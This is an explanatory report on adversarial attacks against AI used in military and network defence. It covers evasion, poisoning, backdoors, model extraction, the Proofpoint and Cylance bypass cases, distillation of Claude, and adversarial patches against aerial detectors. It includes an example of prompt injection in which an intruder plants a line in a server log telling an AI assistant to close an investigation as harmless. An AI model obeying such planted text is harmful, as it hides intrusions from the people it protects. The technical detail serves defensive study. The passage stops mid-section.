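# How AI systems used in defence give attackers new ways in, and why their security tests go out of date

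## What adversarial AI is and why AI adds to the attack surface

Adversarial AI is the study and practice of attacking machine-learning systems through their data, inputs, outputs or components, and of protecting them. Machine learning is the kind of artificial intelligence in which a computer finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Almost all AI now in use comes from machine learning, according to *Machine learning principles* by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises government and business on computer security.

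Defence here covers the work of both armed forces and network defenders, the people who protect an organisation's computers. A measure that protects the AI model itself is called a countermeasure. Armed forces use AI to pick out targets, steer robotic vehicles and advise commanders. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry, lists these uses as fairly well understood. Network defenders use AI to filter email, detect malicious software and investigate intrusions. Both groups install AI to stop opponents, who therefore have a reason to break it from the first day, while few people have a comparable reason to break a program that recommends films.

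A system's attack surface is the set of all points where an attacker can put something into it, get something out of it, or alter it. The way engineers make a learned model gives it points of attack that ordinary software lacks.

### Why a learned model has no faulty line to patch

A hand-written rule for spotting intruders might raise an alert if one machine fails to log in more than 20 times in a minute. An intruder who tries 19 passwords a minute gets past it. The programmer can then find the line of code that sets the limit, change the number and check the result.

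A learned detector contains no such line. Engineers collect $n$ records of network traffic, where $x_i$ is a numerical description of a connection (its length, destination, volume of data and so on) and $y_i$ is its label, "attack" or "normal". They choose a model $f$ whose answers depend on a set of adjustable numbers, the weights $\theta$. A training algorithm then searches for the weights that make the average error on the collection as small as possible:

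$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_{\theta}(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $L$, the loss, is a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the label. The formula constrains the model's answers only for the records in the collection, and an attacker can choose other inputs after training has ended.

When such a detector misses an attack, the fault does not lie in any single weight. Engineers can add the missed example and retrain the detector, but this changes many weights at once, which also changes its answers to other inputs. *Hacking AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that developers often cannot patch these weaknesses as they would patch ordinary software, so the weaknesses persist. The NCSC, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance*, says that software security "relies on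 understanding how a component or system works". Engineers can learn very little about how a detector works by reading its weights.

Researchers can prove that some cryptographic methods are secure under stated conditions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that no comparable proofs currently exist for widely used machine learning algorithms. Engineers therefore adopt most countermeasures because they seem to work in practice, and a new attack method may defeat them.

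### One intrusion detector, from collection to alert

*Attack surface of machine learning*, from the think tank interface, divides the attack surface into the training environment, the deployment environment and the outside world. A network-intrusion detector has weak points in all three.

NCC Group's *Adversarial machine learning approaches and defences* explains that a supplier can train this kind of product on the customer's own traffic, because what counts as normal varies between networks and from month to month. If the company records four weeks of traffic while an intruder already inside sends out a little data every night, the training data will include those transfers labelled "normal".

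The next stage, training, needs more than data. Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency, ASD (2025), lists the model, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services as other components an organisation may have to obtain from outside. Someone who alters a software library on the training machine can change the resulting detector without touching any traffic records. Vassilev and colleagues give the random-number generator as an example of code an attacker might modify.

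Training produces a file of weights, which engineers copy, store and send to the machines that will run the detector. An attacker who can write to the file can change the detector's behaviour, and one who can read it can practise attacks on an exact copy.

Once deployed, the detector receives live traffic, some of which the intruder writes. No access control can prevent this, because the detector has to examine what strangers send. The intruder can send the stolen data slowly, split it among several destinations or pad it until it resembles a nightly backup. CSET points out that some attacks on machine learning need little or no access to the victim's network, which also makes them harder to notice.

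The last target is the detector's output, which consists of alerts and often a score for how suspicious a connection looks. If attackers can see the scores, they can use them to adjust their traffic until it looks less suspicious. They can also target the people who read the alerts. On a network with ten million connections a day, a false-alarm rate of one in ten thousand produces a thousand false alerts daily. An attacker who provokes a few thousand more can hide the real one among them, or push the staff into making the detector less sensitive.

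Some detectors keep training after deployment, which the NCSC calls continual learning. This leaves data collection open to attack for as long as the product runs. A system's weak points therefore depend on its design. According to interface, a system that learns only in deployment has no earlier training set to corrupt.

### The main kinds of attack

*Evasion* means changing an input so that a deployed model gets it wrong. IBM's Chinese-language explainer *什么是对抗性机器学习？* ("What is adversarial machine learning?") describes how university researchers in 2017 put a few small stickers on a stop sign and made an image model classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

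*Poisoning* means planting data in a model's training set to change what it learns. According to IBM, Twitter users did this to Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 by feeding it abusive messages until it began to post abuse. Poisoning can also create a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger appears. For example, a detector with a backdoor might work normally except on connections that carry a particular string of bytes.

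*Model extraction* means copying all or part of a model's behaviour by querying it. IBM describes a 2023 case in which a team spent 50 dollars on queries to a language model and built a copy that imitated its reading comprehension with 87 per cent accuracy.

*Membership inference* means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. It is possible because many models tend to be more confident on records they were trained on than on new ones. For example, an attacker with part of a person's medical file could use it to query a model that a psychiatric hospital trained on its patients' records. Unusually high confidence would suggest that the person had been a patient there.

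Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce text by predicting what should follow the text they receive. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. For instance, an intruder might put a sentence into a web server's log telling an AI assistant to close the investigation as harmless. The NCSC's *Thinking about the security of AI systems* uses the term for any input that a user designs to make the model misbehave, while Vassilev and colleagues distinguish direct prompting by the user from indirect injection through documents and web pages. Indirect injection is the greater worry for a security tool because the tool's user is an honest analyst, but some of the material it processes comes from the intruder.

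### Threat models, and how NIST sorts the attacks

A claim that a detector is secure means little without a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For the detector above, the threat model might describe an intruder who wants to copy a customer database without causing an alert, knows which product the company bought but not its weights, and controls one laptop on the network. If testers assume this intruder and find no way through, they still don't know whether the detector is secure against an intruder who can also write to the model file. The NCSC also advises designers to ask what would happen to the wider system if the model's error rate suddenly rose, and how anyone would notice, since they cannot rely on the model to report it.

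Researchers vary the attacker's knowledge more than any other part of a threat model. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and, under the NIST definition, also the training data and training settings. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. In a *grey-box* attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its weights. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that white-box attacks require very strong assumptions, but defend them as a test against the worst case. They call black-box attacks the most practical because the attacker needs only the interface that ordinary customers use.

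An attacker can send inputs to a public web service and see how it responds. This is harder with a detector inside a company, where the intruder often cannot tell whether an alert went off, but an attacker can get around this by buying the same product and experimenting on it at home. Keeping a model's weights secret also gives less protection than one might expect, because many organisations adapt an openly available model. The NCSC warns that an attacker who knows which model was used can develop an attack on the public version, with full knowledge of its internals, and then use it against the private one.

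The 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle when the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. It separates predictive systems, which assign a label or a number to an input, from generative ones, which produce text or images. The detector is predictive, while an assistant that summarises its alerts is generative. The table lists some of the attacks that Vassilev and colleagues place under each goal.

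| Attacker's goal | Predictive systems | Generative systems |
|---|---|---|
| Availability: keep others from using the system | Data and model poisoning; energy-latency attacks, which use up computing time and power | Data poisoning; direct and indirect prompt injection |
| Integrity: make it produce the results the attacker wants | Evasion; targeted and backdoor poisoning | Prompt injection; targeted and backdoor poisoning |
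| Privacy: obtain data or details of the model | Model extraction; membership inference; reconstruction of training data | Membership inference; extraction of data or prompts; compromise of connected resources |
| Misuse: get round limits on harmful use | None | Prompt injection |

The index also has a heading for supply-chain attacks, and model poisoning is the only entry under it for either type of system. In June 2025, NIST posted a notice of an error on the first page of the index in Vassilev and colleagues, which is relevant to anyone looking up the identifiers.

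The scheme is useful to someone planning a test because it shows what capabilities an attacker needs for each attack. Evasion requires only control of the input at deployment, and extraction requires the ability to send queries. Backdoor poisoning is the only class in the literature that requires control of both the training data and the later input, because the attacker has to plant the trigger and later use it. Vassilev and colleagues leave break-ins on the surrounding platform to ordinary cyber-security taxonomies.

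### How much larger the surface is

The NCSC's *Understanding adversarial attacks against Machine Learning and AI* covers a wider range of attacks. According to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*, the agency sorts attacks into seven classes, including tampering with the stored model and attacking the hardware that runs it, and links them to eight goals. The agency also says that machine-learning systems have a larger attack surface than traditional software because developers build them quickly, their architectures differ from those of other programs, the models are very large, and many of their components are open-source.

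These reasons are not equally strong. Plenty of ordinary software is also rushed to customers and contains open-source parts. Size and architecture are more specific to AI, since nobody can review several billion weights by reading them, and tools that scan program code for known flaws don't work on a table of numbers. A better argument is that a company that installs a learned detector keeps every opening the previous system had, from administrators' passwords to unpatched operating systems, and adds new ones through the training set, the weights file and the scores the detector produces.

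AI adds to the attack surface, but that does not show which openings attackers will prefer. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, Schneier (2023) expected insecure ordinary software to be the likely way into most such systems. Digital Watch reports the NCSC's position that standard security controls remain the foundation, but that weaknesses specific to machine learning often need dedicated measures that are neither mature nor widespread. According to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, the agency's head, Richard Horne, expects incidents to rise because attackers can now find and exploit old vulnerabilities at scale, not because of new ways of attack. However, the same article reports the agency's claim that AI in critical infrastructure has enlarged the attack surface of military networks, hospitals and power stations.

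An AI system's attack surface can also change over time. Ireland's cyber-security centre (NCSC-IE) points out in its *AI risk assessment* (2026) that new data, model updates and contact with users can change how a system behaves, so new vulnerabilities may appear after deployment. A test result therefore describes the system only as it was on the day of the test.

### From spam filters to deep networks

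The earliest attacks were simple. In 2004 researchers showed that spammers could beat a learned spam filter by adding "good words", words common in legitimate mail. Such a filter scores each word and adds up the scores. In an invented example, "pills" counts 3, "free" counts 2 and the filter blocks anything above 4, so it blocks an advertisement for free pills, which scores 5. If the spammer adds "meeting" and "regards", which count minus 1 each, the total drops to 3 and the advertisement reaches the inbox.

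Poisoning also began in network defence. Vassilev and colleagues trace it to attacks in 2006 on software that generated signatures for computer worms, and in 2008 on spam classifiers.

From 2013 and 2014 researchers turned to deep neural networks, models that pass an input through many layers of weights, and the field grew to the more than 11,000 papers that Vassilev and colleagues count from 2021 to July 2024. The best-known example, which IBM dates to 2015, is a photograph of a panda. Researchers at Google added faint visual noise to it, and the model classified the picture as a gibbon, with more confidence than it had given to "panda". Their recipe, the fast gradient sign method, turns the training procedure round. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss $L$; the attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture $x$ to increase it:

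$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss fastest, and $\varepsilon$ keeps each change too small to see. The attack needs only one gradient calculation. A later method, projected gradient descent, repeats the step dozens or hundreds of times with smaller changes, which produces stronger attacks but takes more computation.

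This method suits images because an attacker can make a pixel very slightly brighter. An attacker can't change the words in an email or the code in a program by such small amounts, and one careless change to the code can stop the program from running.

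## An email filter and a malware detector beaten through what they revealed

An attacker can add words to an email or data to a program to shift a model's score, while the malicious part keeps working unchanged. The attacker only has to find out which additions make the model more likely to classify the email or program as harmless. In 2019, researchers found such additions for two commercial security products, a spam filter from Proofpoint and an antivirus program from Cylance. They started from the model scores that both products displayed.

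### How two consultants copied Proofpoint's spam filter

Proofpoint's email filter wrote the scores it had calculated for a message into the email's header, a block of technical information that mail programs normally hide. Proofpoint explained in its *Response to CVE-2019-20364* (2020) that customers mainly use these scores to follow the filter's results in other software. The document's title transposes two digits of the flaw's catalogue number, which is CVE-2019-20634.

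Outsiders could also get the scores. If someone emailed a nonexistent address at a customer's company, the filter might score the message and pass it on, and the company's mail server would then return it as undeliverable with the scores still in the header.

Pearce and Landers, two consultants at Silent Break Security, collected scored emails and trained their own model on them. They presented the code at the security conference DerbyCon and then published it in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019).

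Their method was model extraction. The attacker begins by sending the target model $F$ a number of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$, here emails, and recording the score $s_i = F(x_i)$ that comes back for each. The inputs and scores then serve as the training set for a substitute model $g$. The attacker chooses its weights $\phi$ so that its scores come as close as possible to the recorded ones, for example by making the average squared difference small:

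$$\hat{\phi} = \arg\min_{\phi} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big(g_{\phi}(x_i) - s_i\big)^2$$

This formula is similar to the one for training a detector, but it uses the target's scores in place of the labels. The attacker doesn't need Proofpoint's training data or design, and nobody has to label emails as spam or legitimate by hand.

According to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, a copy of a case record from the catalogue of attacks on AI kept by the US research organisation MITRE, the header contained several scores. The two consultants used correlations to pick the one that best reflected the filter's overall result. This score usually lay between 1 and 999 and was higher for safer messages. The consultants' substitute was a neural network that used the words in each email but ignored their order.

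An attacker can experiment on a substitute as often as they like without anyone noticing. Pearce and Landers searched theirs for the most influential words and found, for instance, that "unsub" was associated with bad scores and "tyson" with good ones. A spammer might have guessed the link for "unsub", but hardly anyone would guess the one for "tyson", which is probably an accident of Proofpoint's training data.

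In the last step, the attacker tries inputs that fool the substitute on the original target. If they fool the target too, the attack has transferred. Hoffman (2021), in CSET's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, reports that attacks often transfer between models trained for the same task. Such models tend to learn the same regularities, and a substitute trained on the target's own scores is more likely than most to share them. The substitute only needs to rank candidate words in roughly the right order for the attacker to test a million versions of an email on it and send the target only the best few.

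According to PromptRiskDB, the researchers used these insights to write malicious emails that received better scores from the real filter and got past it. Neither that record nor Proofpoint's reply gives the number of emails in the training set or the share of malicious emails that got through. The case therefore shows that extraction worked against a commercial filter, but not how reliably.

Proofpoint disputed the importance of the result. It said that the copied engine detects only spam and is not used to block viruses, and that the copied score is an intermediate one that the product does not use directly to block anything. It added that most customers also run a second engine, which updates its model in real time and separately for each recipient. The company rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, or low, on a standard severity scale. It recommended that customers configure the filter to reject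 mail for non-existent recipients, so that no scores come back, and let them leave the scores out of the header. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* lists versions up to 8 September 2019 as affected, while Proofpoint lists every version, which is consistent with the behaviour being a deliberate part of the product.

The second engine is Proofpoint's best argument, because a copy of a model that changes for every recipient is out of date almost at once. Its point about the intermediate score is weaker, because an attacker only needs a number that moves in the same direction as the decision. The consultants had picked this score because it was related to the filter's scores for spam and phishing.

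### How text from a game disguised malware

Antivirus programs traditionally compare files with signatures, fragments of code known from earlier malware. Cylance instead built its product around a neural network, which it said could recognise malware that nobody had seen before. Two researchers in Sydney bought a copy and found that its log, at the most detailed setting, showed a score for each file, from −1000 for the most malicious to +1000 for the most harmless (Skylight Cyber, *Cylance, I Kill You!*, 2019).

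The researchers did not need to train a substitute, because antivirus software runs on the customer's own computer and everyone who buys it receives the model too. After taking the program apart, they could run Cylance's scoring on any file, and so had the knowledge that a white-box attack requires. The model described each file by 7,000 numerical features, condensed these to 256, transformed them into another 256 and then calculated a single score. Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, gave a much larger figure, 4 million, in Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019). Skylight Cyber supposed that Cylance had started with a very long list of features and kept the most useful ones.

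Many of the 7,000 features depended on strings, the pieces of readable text inside a program file, such as error messages. Strings are easy to add because a file can contain text that the program never uses. To work out which strings the model treated as harmless, the researchers looked at another part of the product, a short list of program families that could override the main model's score. These families were apparently listed because the model had raised false alarms about them, and one was a well-known online game. The researchers guessed that Cylance had also retrained the model to accept the game, and that the model now relied on the game's strings as signs of a harmless file.

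The researchers added strings from the game to known malware without changing the malicious code. The score of Mimikatz, a popular hacking tool, went from −852 to 999. The method worked on all ten programs in a published list of the most common malware of May 2019. The researchers then tried 384 malicious files from online collections. Vice reports that the average score rose from −0.92 to 0.63 on a scale from −1 to 1, and that about 84 per cent of the files escaped detection. Adding the strings more than once raised the share to 88.54 per cent (340 files). The researchers also ran modified malware on virtual machines protected by the product, which did not stop it.

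According to SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*, the company denied that this was a universal bypass and said it got round one component of the product in certain circumstances. The trial on the virtual machines is evidence against this, since the other components could have acted there too. Permeh told Vice that the product also used signatures and fixed rules but the AI took precedence. He accepted that the model might have "overestimated the goodness" of some attributes.

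CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning written at Carnegie Mellon University, cites a success rate of about 85 per cent from Skylight Cyber's researchers and 50 per cent from Cylance's internal tests. It does not explain the gap, but concludes that an attacker would need little effort in either case.

Skylight Cyber had not warned Cylance before going to the press. Cylance sent out a patch on 21 July 2019, three days after publication. The patch added checks for tampering to the part of the program that reads files, strengthened the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance called the flaw fully remediated, but the CERT Coordination Center was less sure. It expected the patch to stop the published strings and make similar tricks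 harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left an attacker enough room to evade detection. Seven weeks later, Skylight Cyber reported that the original strings still worked on the home edition, though it had not been able to check the business edition.

### Why hiding the scores only raises the cost

Leaving the scores out of the header removes the easiest source of training data for a copy of the filter. A score between 1 and 999 carries up to about ten bits, since $\log_2 999 \approx 10$, while a verdict of "spam" or "not spam" carries at most one.

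The invented filter from the previous section blocks any message that scores above 4, and the word "meeting" counts minus 1. A spammer who can see scores can learn that weight in two queries, by submitting a message that scores 9 and then adding "meeting", which lowers the score to 8. A spammer who sees only verdicts learns nothing from the same two queries, because the filter blocks both messages. But if he first cuts the message down to "free pills", which scores 5 and is only just blocked, adding "meeting" gets it delivered. From then on, he can find good words with one query each. Hiding the scores forces him to do some preparation and keeps him from learning the exact weights.

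Verdicts are much harder to hide, because a spammer can open a mailbox behind the same filter and see what arrives, and a malware author can buy the antivirus program. Cylance's log was convenient but not necessary, since Skylight Cyber later got the same numbers by calling the scoring function directly.

Some attackers may not need to query the target. Hoffman warns that defenders can't assume they are safe just because nobody has probed their system. A spammer could train a substitute on a public collection of old mail and rely on attacks that beat it transferring to the target. This substitute will resemble the target less than one trained on the target's own scores, so more attempts will fail, but a spammer loses almost nothing when a message is blocked.

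Another approach is to make the additions useless, whether or not the attacker knows the weights. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), researchers assumed that the spammer knew the whole model and could pick the best words from it. They then trained a filter under the condition that no weight may be negative. If $x_j$ is the number of times word $j$ appears and $w_j$ is its weight, the spam score is

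$$\sum_j w_j x_j, \qquad w_j \ge 0 \text{ for every } j,$$

and adding a word can never lower it. Lowd and Meek, who had studied the good-word attack in 2005, thought that only regular retraining would stop it.

The 2018 researchers claimed to have solved only one part of the spam problem, the attack that takes the least effort. A spammer can still misspell or replace the words that the filter treats as signs of spam. The constraint also stops the filter from using evidence that a message is legitimate, because it rules out negative weights.

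### What a more robust detector gives up

That loss is an example of what Hoffman calls the accuracy-robustness trade-off. Accuracy is how well a detector does on ordinary inputs, and robustness is how well it does on inputs designed to fool it. Hoffman gives the example of a model that learns to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. This rule makes the model more accurate on similar pictures, but also makes it easy to fool with a picture of a husky in snow. Engineers can train the model to ignore snow, but it then has less information to use.

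The strings used to fool Cylance's malware detector fit this description. Nearly every file that contains text from a popular game is harmless, so a model trained for accuracy will treat that text as a sign that a file is safe, which works until an attacker adds the text to malware.

For many systems, a developer can choose between better ordinary performance and better resistance to attack by asking how likely an attack is. Hoffman imagines a choice between a self-driving car that crashes once in a million miles and one that crashes once in a hundred thousand but is harder to deceive. If few people have the means and motive to attack the car, the first is better. A malware detector always faces attackers, so its developer has to choose which ones to stop. For example, training a detector on disguised malicious traffic may make it worse at spotting the undisguised kind.

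Some invented figures show how the choice works. Detector A catches 99 per cent of ordinary malware but only 10 per cent of disguised malware. Detector B, which its developers have hardened, catches 95 per cent of ordinary malware and 80 per cent of disguised malware. If a share $p$ of incoming malware is disguised, A catches $0.99 - 0.89p$ of the total and B catches $0.95 - 0.15p$. B catches more when $p$ exceeds $0.04/0.74$, or about 5.4 per cent. The vendor cannot control $p$, which may be close to zero until someone publishes a method like Skylight Cyber's and then rise within days.

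The vendor of a detector that has to keep learning faces this choice at every update. Malware changes, so the vendor retrains the model, often on files from many customers. Hoffman points out that events on unrelated networks can then affect the security of an important government network that uses the same product. For instance, if home users complain that the product blocks their games, the vendor might relax the model that also protects a ministry. Meanwhile, attackers keep probing and learn from one another's successes.

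Retraining can also undo earlier work. Scott-Hayward (2022), in *Securing AI-based Security Systems*, lists "catastrophic forgetting" among the basic weaknesses of AI, where a model that has to process new data can lose the ability to classify the old. She recommends adversarial training, in which engineers add correctly labelled attack examples to the training data, but found that developers applied it ad hoc. She also wants evidence of robustness tests to be a minimum requirement for accepting any AI-based security system.

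The size of the trade-off in practice is less clear. Hoffman writes that researchers have observed it in a range of settings and that accuracy and robustness "may be" fundamentally in conflict. In the Cylance case, the two sides disagreed about it. Adi Ashkenazy of Skylight Cyber told Vice that the bias towards games prevented false alarms, so Cylance could hardly remove it without losing accuracy. Permeh expected retraining to be quick. The CERT Coordination Center's warning gives no detection or false-alarm rates from before and after the patch, so it doesn't show who was right.

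Hoffman, Skylight Cyber and the CERT Coordination Center all recommend combining learned detectors with other kinds, such as signatures and fixed rules, so that an attacker who fools one still has to get past the others. This helps only if the other detectors can overrule the learned one. In Cylance's product, the learned detector took precedence.

### From copied filters to copied language models

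Spam filters have since moved to newer kinds of model, and researchers have kept attacking them. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) examines how altered emails affect six types of neural network, including DistilBERT, a compact language model that engineers adapt to tasks such as sorting mail. The test emails came from three public collections, one of them from 2007, so the results are a better guide to the models than to the mail companies receive today. The paper also describes AI-written emails as a significant threat to filters.

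Two consultants used model extraction to copy a spam filter, but in 2026 American developers reported that competitors were copying their language models on a large scale. They call the method distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. It follows the same steps as extraction but uses written answers instead of scores. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, notes that most leading companies with proprietary models forbid outsiders to do so.

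The most detailed account comes from an interested party, the American company Anthropic. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese developers of extracting the abilities of its model Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The exchanges ran through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account, so a limit on requests per customer would have caught little. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It described resellers who spread requests over large networks of accounts and replaced each account the company closed.

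A single request of this kind can look harmless. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt, aimed at one narrow ability. Some prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which is better training material than the answer alone. A developer who leaves the reasoning out of the answers therefore has the same problem as Proofpoint had with its scores, because a determined copier can reconstruct part of it.

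Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint in a letter of 12 February to a US congressional committee. It adds that many people accuse the same American companies of training their models on other people's data without permission. In June Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of a still larger campaign. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, quotes a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress.

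The accusations widened in September, when US agencies including the National Security Agency named six Chinese companies in an advisory and Anthropic attributed campaigns to seven. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) puts one Alibaba operation at 151 million exchanges, about nine times the February total for three companies.

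The number of exchanges does not show how much the copiers gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector. In its February account, Anthropic says that the Chinese developers' advances depend "in significant part" on American models, but it does not compare their models with and without the copied material. The company also used the episode to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it had long supported.

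Distillers also have a different purpose: they want a capable model of their own, whereas Pearce and Landers copied Proofpoint's model to beat the original. Anthropic's February account does not mention anyone using a copy to prepare attacks on Claude. Anthropic's security concern was that copied models would lack the original's safeguards against uses such as cyber-attacks, and that foreign governments could build them into military and surveillance systems.

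Anthropic responded with tools that detect coordinated accounts, stricter checks on new customers and work on making Claude's answers less useful for training. These measures are designed for copiers who send the queries themselves. According to ClawBeat, some of the accused companies bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct querying. The people in those transcripts may have been ordinary customers asking ordinary questions, in which case a detection tool would find nothing suspicious in their accounts.

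## Hiding aircraft and vehicles from image recognition

Slightly changing every pixel of a picture requires access to the image file, and armed forces can rarely edit the enemy's photographs. They have to change what the camera sees instead, using paint, printed patterns or other available materials. Researchers who tried this outdoors had less success than they did on a computer.

### How tiny changes add up

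Suppose a very simple detector multiplies the brightness $x_i$ of each pixel by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results and reports an aircraft if the score is above zero:

$$s(x) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i x_i$$

Here $d$ is the number of pixels and $b$ is a constant. The attacker wants to lower the score but may change each pixel by no more than $\varepsilon$. The best plan is to darken every pixel that has a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and brighten every pixel that has a negative weight by $\varepsilon$. Each pixel then lowers the score by $\varepsilon |w_i|$, which is the most it can contribute, so the largest possible shift is

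$$s(x) - s(x') = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|$$

Suppose a picture has 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, and the detector's weights have a mean absolute size of 0.01. Changing every pixel by $\varepsilon = 0.02$, in whichever direction lowers the "aircraft" score, reduces that score by $0.02 \times 10{,}000 \times 0.01 = 2$. Each pixel changes by about five steps on the usual scale of 256 levels, which is hard to see. If the detector converts scores into probabilities with the standard logistic function, a drop of 2 can reduce the probability of "aircraft" from 73 per cent (a score of 1) to 27 per cent (a score of −1).

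Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect on the score, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.01, random changes of 0.02 typically move the score by $0.02 \times \sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.01^2} = 0.02$, a hundredth as much as the attack does. The attack works because the attacker picks the right direction for each pixel, which requires the signs of the weights or a good guess at them.

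For very small changes to an image, an image model behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the gradient, even though it is not linear overall. The fast gradient sign method makes the change that would most increase the model's error if this approximation were exact.

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study of the risks to the US Department of Defense, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) used this method to measure how much an attacker needs to know. They trained a small neural network on a public collection of tiny photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cars, ships and dogs. It classified 73 per cent of new pictures correctly. They then attacked it five times, varying how much the attacker knew. In every case except the white-box one, the attacker had to train a substitute network and hope that an attack designed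 on it would transfer to the original.

| What the attacker knew | Model's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights (white-box) | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither (black-box) | 18% |

Keeping everything about the target model secret raised its accuracy under attack by only ten percentage points. To test whether the pictures were so uniform that any substitute model would resemble the target, Zhang and colleagues repeated the black-box attack with a substitute trained on heavily blurred pictures. The target's accuracy was 20 per cent, compared with 18 per cent in the original black-box attack. They still advise armed forces to protect their training data and model details, because an attacker without them has to collect and label their own data.

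They also tried two countermeasures. The first split the training data into three parts, trained a model on each and kept two models in reserve in case someone stole the other. Each model was weaker because it had only a third of the data, and their accuracy was only 10 to 12 per cent under the black-box attack. The second scrambled the pixels in a way the attacker could not easily copy. This made the attacks much less effective but lowered the model's accuracy by 20 per cent.

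### From altered pixels to printed patches

In all these tests the attacker could edit the image file. An enemy who can do that has already broken into the network carrying the images, and could probably do something more destructive there. Zhang and colleagues therefore assumed that an army trying to hide a vehicle would have to change the vehicle or the ground around it.

An adversarial patch is a pattern designed for this purpose. It covers only part of the scene, but the attacker can change the colours there as much as he likes. In the linear example, a patch of 20 by 20 pixels covers 4 per cent of the picture. If the attacker can change each of its 400 pixels by 0.5 in the right direction, the score shifts by $400 \times 0.01 \times 0.5 = 2$, as much as before. A person would notice the patch at once, but analysts who rely on software to choose which images to examine may never see that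 one.

A camera may see the patch from any side, at any distance and in any light, so a pattern that works in one photograph is of little use. The designer therefore looks for a patch $P$ that works well on average:

$$P^{*} = \arg\max_{P} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[L\big(f(A(x, P, t)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $A(x,P,t)$ is the picture $x$ with the patch pasted in after a random transformation $t$, $f$ is the detection model, and $y$ is the model's output without the patch. The computer picks a picture, then turns, resizes, moves and brightens the patch at random and pastes it in. It calculates how each pixel of the patch should change to increase the model's error, changes the pixels slightly that way, and starts again with another picture. After many thousands of rounds, features that helped from only one angle have mostly averaged out. Researchers call this expectation over transformation.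 The method prepares the patch only for the range of conditions that the designer chose to include.

The printer imposes limits too. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, trained their patches to minimise the following quantity for each picture:

$$\max(S) + 0.01 \cdot \mathrm{NPS}(P) + 2.5 \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P)$$

$S$ stands for the model's objectness scores, which measure its confidence that there is an object at a given place. Minimising the highest score lowers the model's confidence in whichever detection is still the strongest. NPS, the non-printability score, rises when the patch contains colours that a printer can't reproduce. TV, total variation, rises with abrupt changes of colour between neighbouring pixels, so minimising it favours smoother patterns. Researchers are still working on the colour problem. *Printability-Constrained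 Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) deals with decals for cameras almost directly overhead and uses measured ink gamuts, the ranges of colour that real inks can produce.

### A Jeep in the Mojave Desert

Pasting a patch into a picture is much cheaper than printing it and hiring an aircraft. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022), which proposes a patch for hiding aircraft, cites several earlier attacks on aerial detectors that researchers had tried only on a computer.

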